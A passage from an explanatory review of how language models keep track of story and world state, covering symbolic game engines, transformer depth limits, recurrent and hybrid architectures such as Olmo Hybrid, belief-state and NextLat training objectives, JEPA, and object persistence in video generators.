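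In tests on five continuation prompts, all this checking made ConWriter use between 3 and 13 times as many tokens per story as the model alone.

### Letting a program make the changes

A ledger check still has to interpret prose, for example to decide whether "the door gave way" means the door is open. An engine avoids this by changing its own state first. Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues presented such a system in *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, at a 2026 conference on computational creativity.

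The player can type anything. A language model reads the input, the current state and a list of available changes, and proposes which changes to make. It can propose moving an object, making a blocked place reachable, or moving the player. A program checks each proposal and carries out those that pass. Unlike in classic interactive fiction, the author doesn't have to anticipate the player's action, only its result, so different ways of opening a door can lead to the same change.

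Eight people each played and completed two short scenarios, in English or Spanish, with Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3 70B. In the first, a girl has to get past a locked garden door and bring her turtle to the kitchen. In the second, a gaucho (a South American cowboy) has to put out a wall of fire and solve a riddle to reach a prisoner.

Góngora and colleagues went through every turn and found several kinds of failure:

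- **Names.** Many players called the turtle by its nickname, Hojita. The model sometimes used that name in its proposal, and the program rejected the move because it knew no such object.
- **Order.** The program always moved objects before it moved the player. If a player walked to the kitchen and then put the turtle down, it tried to put the turtle down first.
- **Missing details.** The system remembered only what was in its structured state, so it lost details from earlier dialogue. In one case, it couldn't work out which hammer a player meant by "the other hammer".
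- **Wrong judgements.** Two players gave wrong answers to the riddle. The model had the right answer in its prompt but still proposed opening the cell, and the program did so.

A program can easily detect that an object doesn't exist, as in the nickname example, but it can't catch a wrong answer to the riddle if it relies on the model to check it.

The system was also flexible in ways that classic games often aren't. One player got into the garden through a window mentioned in the description, without opening the lock. But when another player tried to summon water by playing a magical tune on the guitar, the model didn't propose any change.

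This was a pilot study with two models that are now several generations old. It had no comparison group playing without the program, so it doesn't show how much the program improved consistency. The scenarios were also so short that finishing them didn't require maintaining the state for long.

### What an engine can guarantee

An engine can guarantee some facts about its own state for any number of turns. Let I be a rule that should always hold, such as "the key is in exactly one place". If I is true of the starting state s₀, and no permitted change T can break it, then it is true of every later state:

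I(s₀), and I(s) ⇒ I(T(s)) for every permitted T, so I(s_t) for all t

If a program moves a key by deleting its old location and adding a new one, the key will have only one location however many times it moves. Notes can't guarantee this, because the model can still write scenes that contradict them. A ledger used to check scenes can guarantee it only if the check never misinterprets one.

A game engine prevents only the contradictions that its rules forbid. WorldAgent-Benchmark's engine, for example, let a model set a gate to "open" without anyone opening it. An engine can also apply its rules correctly to a command that the model has mistranslated. If Tom asks whether the cellar door is locked and the model translates this as "unlock cellar door", the engine may reject the command because Tom has no key. If he does have the key, the engine unlocks a door he only meant to ask about.

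The guarantee also does not cover the prose. Even when the program keeps the door locked, the model may describe Tom feeling the cold air of the cellar. The player then believes the door is open while the program's state still lists it as locked, and the next few turns will make little sense. Góngora and colleagues classified errors in the model's proposals and in the program's handling of them, but did not count such mismatches. To prevent them, a system has to check each passage against the state or use fixed text for important results.

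An author can't foresee every action. If an engine's only rule for the cellar is "unlock the cellar if Tom has the key", it can block him from using a crowbar, which keeps the state consistent but makes the world feel arbitrary. The engine can instead let the model propose a more general change, as Góngora and colleagues' system does. If the change is "make the cellar reachable", Tom can use a crowbar, a window or something nobody has thought of, but the model, rather than the program, decides whether his idea works.

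## Would a different network or training objective keep state better?

Notes, ledgers and engines all leave the language model unchanged. Some researchers have instead tried to build state tracking into the network, by changing either how it processes text or its training objective. They do this partly because of a mathematical limit on what a transformer can compute before it produces its next token.

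### Three cups and a coin

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. It processes all the tokens it has been given in parallel, so only the layers run in sequence. Some tracking problems seem to need more sequential steps as the text gets longer.

Suppose a coin is under the left one of three cups, and someone swaps the cups four times:

| Swap | Where the coin is afterwards |
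|---|---|
| Left and middle | Middle |
| Middle and right | Right |
| Left and right | Left |
| Left and middle | Middle |

Each row depends on the one before it. If the first two swaps happened in the opposite order, the coin would end up on the left. A model therefore can't find the coin from the last swap alone.

Following the swaps one at a time takes one step per swap, but there are two shortcuts. One, which computer scientists call an associative scan, is to combine neighbouring swaps first. Together, the first two swaps send the left cup to the right, the middle cup to the left and the right cup to the middle. The last two happen to have the same combined effect, so the coin moves from left to right and then to the middle. Eight swaps need three rounds of combining, and about a thousand need ten.

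The other shortcut uses arithmetic. Number the places 0, 1 and 2 from left to right. Swapping places i and j moves a coin from place x to place i + j − x, counting in a circle so that 3 is the same as 0. For the four swaps, i + j is 1, 3, 2 and 1. The coin starts at 0, so it ends at

0 − 1 + 3 − 2 + 1 = 1

which is the middle. A network can add up any number of such terms in parallel, so three cups don't require more layers as the swaps increase. For five cups, nobody knows a comparable formula, and most researchers believe there isn't one.

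### The limit for five cups

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, explain the limit in terms of two classes of problems. Circuits of fixed depth can solve the problems in TC⁰, using logic gates and gates that count their inputs. The class NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, while tracking swaps of five objects is one of the hardest problems in NC¹. No such transformer can therefore track five cups through an unlimited number of swaps, provided that:

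- The number of layers stays fixed as the text gets longer.
- The model writes no intermediate steps.
- The numbers inside the network have limited precision. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives a version for ordinary attention, in which a TC⁰ circuit reproduces the transformer's output with a negligible error.
- TC⁰ and NC¹ really are different. This was still an unproved conjecture when Merrill and colleagues published their paper in April 2026.

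The limit says nothing about a text of a given length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers can track any world with finitely many states through n actions. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 actions, and 80 layers for about 262,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding up.)

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained transformers on sequences of rearrangements of five objects. According to the line they fitted to their best results, six layers can handle about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers about 310. Doubling the length of the sequence takes about five more layers. Widening the layers helped much less. Making six-layer networks eight times wider raised the length they could handle only from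 about 9 to 30.

Tracking Mara's key is usually easier than this. If Tom puts the key in a drawer, its new location doesn't depend on the old one, so the model only needs to find the latest sentence that moved the key. The limit matters when a change depends on the current state, as when two characters swap whatever they are holding. Few stories contain hundreds of such swaps, so the limit is a poor explanation for the contradictions in NCP-Bench, where narrators contradicted facts listed in their prompts. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes connecting such theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

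### What transformers learn when trained on rearrangements

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied how trained transformers solve problems like the one with the cups. They mostly used Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, for three objects and for five, and trained the model to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement.

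They considered four methods the model might learn. It could follow the rearrangements one at a time, using a layer for each. With three objects, it could use a fixed number of layers, as the arithmetic shortcut does. It could use an associative scan. Or it could first work out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even (the parity), which rules out half the possible orders, and then use a scan to choose among the rest.

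In a scan, the activations at position t after layer l represent the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements:

h_{t,l} = h_{t−2^(l−1), l−1} · h_{t, l−1}

Here the dot means doing one set of rearrangements and then the other.

Li and colleagues used activation patching to tell the methods apart. They ran the model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement, then copied the activations for an opening stretch of one sequence into the other, at a single layer, and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the information about the first rearrangement had already moved further along the sequence. They found that the opening stretch that no longer affects the answer roughly doubles in length with each layer, as it should in a scan.

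Probes then distinguished the two kinds of scan. In some models, a probe could read parity from early layers, and some attention heads attended specifically to rearrangements made of an odd number of swaps. In the others, a probe could read parity only at the last layer or not at all. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. They also found no model that relied entirely on the fixed-depth method, even for three objects, where it would have worked.

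Even the order of the training examples could change which scan a model learned. The type of network and its earlier training mattered more than its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the plain scan and the parity version, while Pythia models usually learned the plain scan if they had already trained on text and the parity version if they had not. Training on parity first pushed models towards the parity version. Models with the plain scan generally handled longer sequences better, but the accuracy of both kinds dropped steeply on sequences much longer than those in training.

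These models were trained specifically on rearrangements, and Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language. In the box experiments, pretrained models seemed to gather the relevant sentences when asked instead of combining changes layer by layer.

### Writing out the steps

Written reasoning lets a transformer take more steps in sequence, because each token it writes becomes input to another pass through all the layers. A model that writes "middle", "right", "left", "middle" as it reads about the cups makes only one easy update at a time. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) cites proofs that a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm given in its input if it can write out its reasoning.

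Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model still can't solve problems outside TC⁰ if the number of steps it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Adding layers is more efficient, since logarithmic growth in their number is enough to solve some of these problems. A network can get the extra layers by running the same block of layers more times on longer texts.

Writing a line after every change slows generation, and a mistake in one line can carry over into all the later ones. In a story, the model also writes this record itself, so the record can leave things out.

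### Networks that carry a memory forward

Before transformers, most neural language models were recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), so it can track the cups by applying each swap as it arrives. In the 2010s, some experimental versions had a separate memory slot for each entity, and each sentence mainly changed the slots for the entities it was about. But recurrent networks were slow to train because they couldn't process a text's tokens in parallel.

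Newer linear recurrent networks avoid this by restricting the update. They multiply the old memory by a matrix and add new information, and a computer can combine many such updates in parallel, much like the swaps in a scan. But the restriction can limit what the networks can compute. Merrill and colleagues report that two well-known designs, S4 and Mamba, have the same TC⁰ limit as transformers. Mamba uses a diagonal matrix, as *DeltaProduct* (2025) notes. Such a matrix can strengthen or weaken each number in memory but can't move it to another place.

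Gated DeltaNet uses a richer matrix. Merrill and colleagues adopted this version of its update:

S_t = S_{t−1} α_t (I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

S_t is the memory after token t, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The vector k_t determines which part of the memory changes, v_t is the new content, and q_t selects what to read out as y_t. The numbers α_t and β_t, both between 0 and 1, control how much of the old content remains.

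The factor of 2, which the original Gated DeltaNet lacks, makes swaps possible. Suppose α and β are 1, k = (1, −1)/√2, and the memory is (1, 0), meaning the coin is under the first of two cups. Without the 2, the matrix turns (1, 0) into (½, ½), which is half a coin under each cup. With the 2, the matrix is a reflection that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the coin has moved to the second cup. According to *DeltaProduct*, one layer of this kind can then track any series of two-object swaps, though other kinds of rearrangement need more layers. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) shows that a layer applying two such reflections per token can also count in a cycle of any length.

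A memory of fixed size can't hold everything in a long text, however. Hybrid networks therefore combine recurrent layers with attention, which can look up old details. Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid on short pieces of program code:

| Task | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track five values through many swaps | Accuracy falls quickly | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
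| Recall one item from a list of 128 | Nearly perfect | 68% | Perfect |
| Do both | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Nearly perfect |

The third task is like having five people swap locker tickets many times and then asking what is in Tom's locker. The model has to track the tickets and remember what is in every locker. Merrill and colleagues also prove that a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network can do this at any length, while neither can do it alone (for the transformer, this assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ).

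Without the factor of 2, the recurrent network's accuracy on the longest swap task fell to 22%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five values. Several released models, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use Gated DeltaNet layers without this factor, so a model with recurrent layers may still be unable to track swaps.

Olmo Hybrid, the full-sized model that Merrill and colleagues trained, replaces three-quarters of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers. It is only slightly larger than the transformer Olmo 3, with 7.0 billion parameters compared with 6.8 billion, and trains about as fast. During generation, each recurrent layer needs about 1 MiB of memory, however long the text. A standard attention layer in the same model would need 512 MiB after 32,000 tokens.

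### Training the network to summarise the past

Another approach keeps the transformer and changes the training. A model that predicts only the next token can leave old facts in the earlier text and look them up when it needs them. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove that even perfect next-token prediction doesn't guarantee a belief state. This is a summary b_t that predicts the rest of the text as well as the full history does:

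P(x_{t+1}, …, x_T | b_t) = P(x_{t+1}, …, x_T | x_1, …, x_t)

Their Belief State Transformer has one encoder, F, that reads the beginning of a text and another, B, that reads the end backwards. From both summaries, it predicts the first and last tokens of the gap between them:

L = −log P(x_{t+1} | F, B) − log P(x_{t+k−1} | F, B)

x_{t+k} is the first token of the ending. If the ending is empty, F must contain enough information to predict the last token of the text. The model can then work backwards from that token, so a perfectly trained F is a belief state.

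Hu and colleagues tested the Belief State Transformer on a puzzle in which several paths lead away from a starting point and only one reaches a given goal. It solved all three versions of the puzzle, while transformers trained in the usual way picked a path at random. But the original model trained at about a fifteenth of the speed of an ordinary transformer, and an improved one at about a quarter.

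Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, present a cheaper method called NextLat. During training, a small extra network receives the current activations h_t and the actual next token, and predicts the next activations, ĥ_{t+1}. The loss has three parts:

L = L_token + λ₁ · distance(h_{t+1}, ĥ_{t+1}) + λ₂ · KL(p(· | h_{t+1}) ‖ p(· | ĥ_{t+1}))

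The first part is the usual loss for next-token prediction. The second is the error in the predicted activations. The third compares the token probabilities produced from the real activations with those produced from the predicted ones. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. If both kinds of prediction were perfect, the activations would be a belief state, because the small network could continue the story from them alone.

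Real training only approximates this. For a novel, the model would also have to fit every fact that could matter later into one list of numbers. After training, the model runs as an ordinary transformer, with attention to the whole text and the same TC⁰ limit.

Teoh and colleagues repeated the Manhattan taxi experiment with random walks, training for longer than Vafa and colleagues had:

| | Next token only | Several tokens ahead | NextLat |
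|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Same continuations after different routes to one place | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Valid routes, 75% chance of a detour at each turn | 85% | 95% | 95% |

NextLat did best at treating one intersection as one place, but predicting several tokens ahead made the model just as good at handling detours.

They also trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 12 rearrangements of five objects. Neither the ordinary transformer nor the NextLat one could handle longer sequences, but NextLat's small extra network, running by itself as a recurrent network, still got more than 95% right on sequences of 36. With one-step predictions, NextLat trained as fast as an ordinary transformer of 1.3 billion parameters. Predicting eight steps ahead made it 44% slower.

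### Results on prose

The gains on ordinary text are smaller, and few of the tests concern persistent facts. Teoh and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. NextLat with two-step predictions raised the average score on eight standard tests from 58.8% to 59.2%, but the average didn't improve with one-step predictions. Both versions were slightly worse at predicting the next token.

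In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) trained small models with NextLat on 10 million words, including children's conversations and film subtitles. NextLat improved accuracy on five of seven language-understanding tasks and made the models better at predicting how people read. For grammar, though, a change to the attention layers mattered more than the training objective.

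Olmo Hybrid has the best results at full scale. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a set of artificial tasks with long inputs, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. It was slightly worse than Olmo 3 at 4,000 tokens. A different method of preparing it for long texts raised its score at 64,000 tokens to 85.0. These scores show that a hybrid can be a good language model, but not whether better state tracking is the reason.

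Two experiments used TinyStories, a collection of simple, computer-written stories. The texts were at most 256 tokens long, or only a few paragraphs. In one experiment, Teoh and colleagues found that NextLat's activations contained more information about words up to 20 tokens ahead (about the length of a sentence) than an ordinary transformer's did.

In the other experiment, models filled in the middle of a story, and GPT-4 judged the Belief State Transformer's version better than that of a transformer trained for this task in 64% of comparisons. It considered qualities such as grammar, flow and creativity, and did not count contradictions. In one story that Hu and colleagues present as a good example, a king burns his foot in a bath that is too hot, then quickly puts his foot in the water.

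These experiments give no direct evidence that a hybrid network or a belief-state objective would keep Mara's key in the well for ten scenes.

### LeCun's proposal

LeCun wants to change what a model predicts. *ER-JEPA* (2026) describes LeCun's 2022 proposal, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, as a way to learn world models that predict abstract states without reconstructing every detail of the input. One encoder turns the known part of the input, x, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Another does the same for the missing part, y. A predictor P then tries to get from the first embedding to the second. In the simplest version, the loss is the squared error:

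L = ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖²

A model watching Tom try the cellar door could learn to predict that the door stays shut without predicting the grain of the wood. Zhu distinguishes such latent-space models from observation-space models, which predict the observation itself. By April 2026, researchers had built latent-space models for video, for graphs, and for images combined with text, according to *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026).

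Text alone is harder for a JEPA because the missing part of a sentence can have several plausible completions, such as "the door held" or "the door swung open". The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two embeddings, which may not represent either outcome. To study this problem, Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained matching JEPA models on images and text. On text, training became unstable, the embeddings grew too similar to each other, and the models then did badly on other tasks. Dinh and Vo conclude that a JEPA for language has to preserve several plausible continuations. NextLat largely avoids the problem because its extra network receives the actual next token before it predicts.

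LLM-JEPA combines the idea with next-token prediction. It trains the model so that the embeddings of two versions of the same content, such as a description and the code that implements it, predict each other. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) reports significant improvements over ordinary fine-tuning on several benchmarks, including one of math word problems. It lists the need for paired data as the main limitation, which is a problem for novels because they rarely come with a second version of each scene.

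*ER-JEPA*, from September 2026, builds on LLM-JEPA by reusing past training examples. Both methods still predict tokens, so they add to the objective LeCun rejects rather than replace it. A related system, VL-JEPA, is closer to the proposal because it predicts embeddings of text for tasks that involve images, and turns them into words only when someone needs the text.

### Events outside the camera's view

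Video shows much more of the physical world than text does, but current video models also lose track of events. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) tested 23 video generators on 9,600 videos. In one scene, a cat on a bedroom floor is about to jump onto the bed. The camera turns away, and when it turns back, the cat should be on the bed.

The generators typically continued from the moment the camera had turned away, so the cat would still be on the floor. Other possible errors were a missing cat, two cats, or a cat that moved with the camera and never left the picture. Lu and colleagues' benchmark, WRBench, therefore first checks whether the camera turned as requested and whether the cat came back clearly into view. It scores the cat's state only after these checks. A language model, Qwen-3.5-9B, judges the scenes by answering yes-or-no questions,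 and the researchers calibrated the automatic scores against 2,547 human verdicts.

Larger models were not reliably better. The 14-billion-parameter version of the video model Wan scored 0.62 out of 1 for the state of returning objects, compared with 0.66 for the 1.3-billion-parameter version. The generators did worse on things that changed condition while staying in place than on things that moved.

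GPT-4 had similar trouble with background changes in text games. Training on video evidently isn't enough to teach a model to keep track of what is out of view. The result doesn't count against JEPA, because these systems generate images, which LeCun's proposal avoids. Lu and colleagues suggest adding a memory that records hidden changes and training models on how events end, but leave both for future work.
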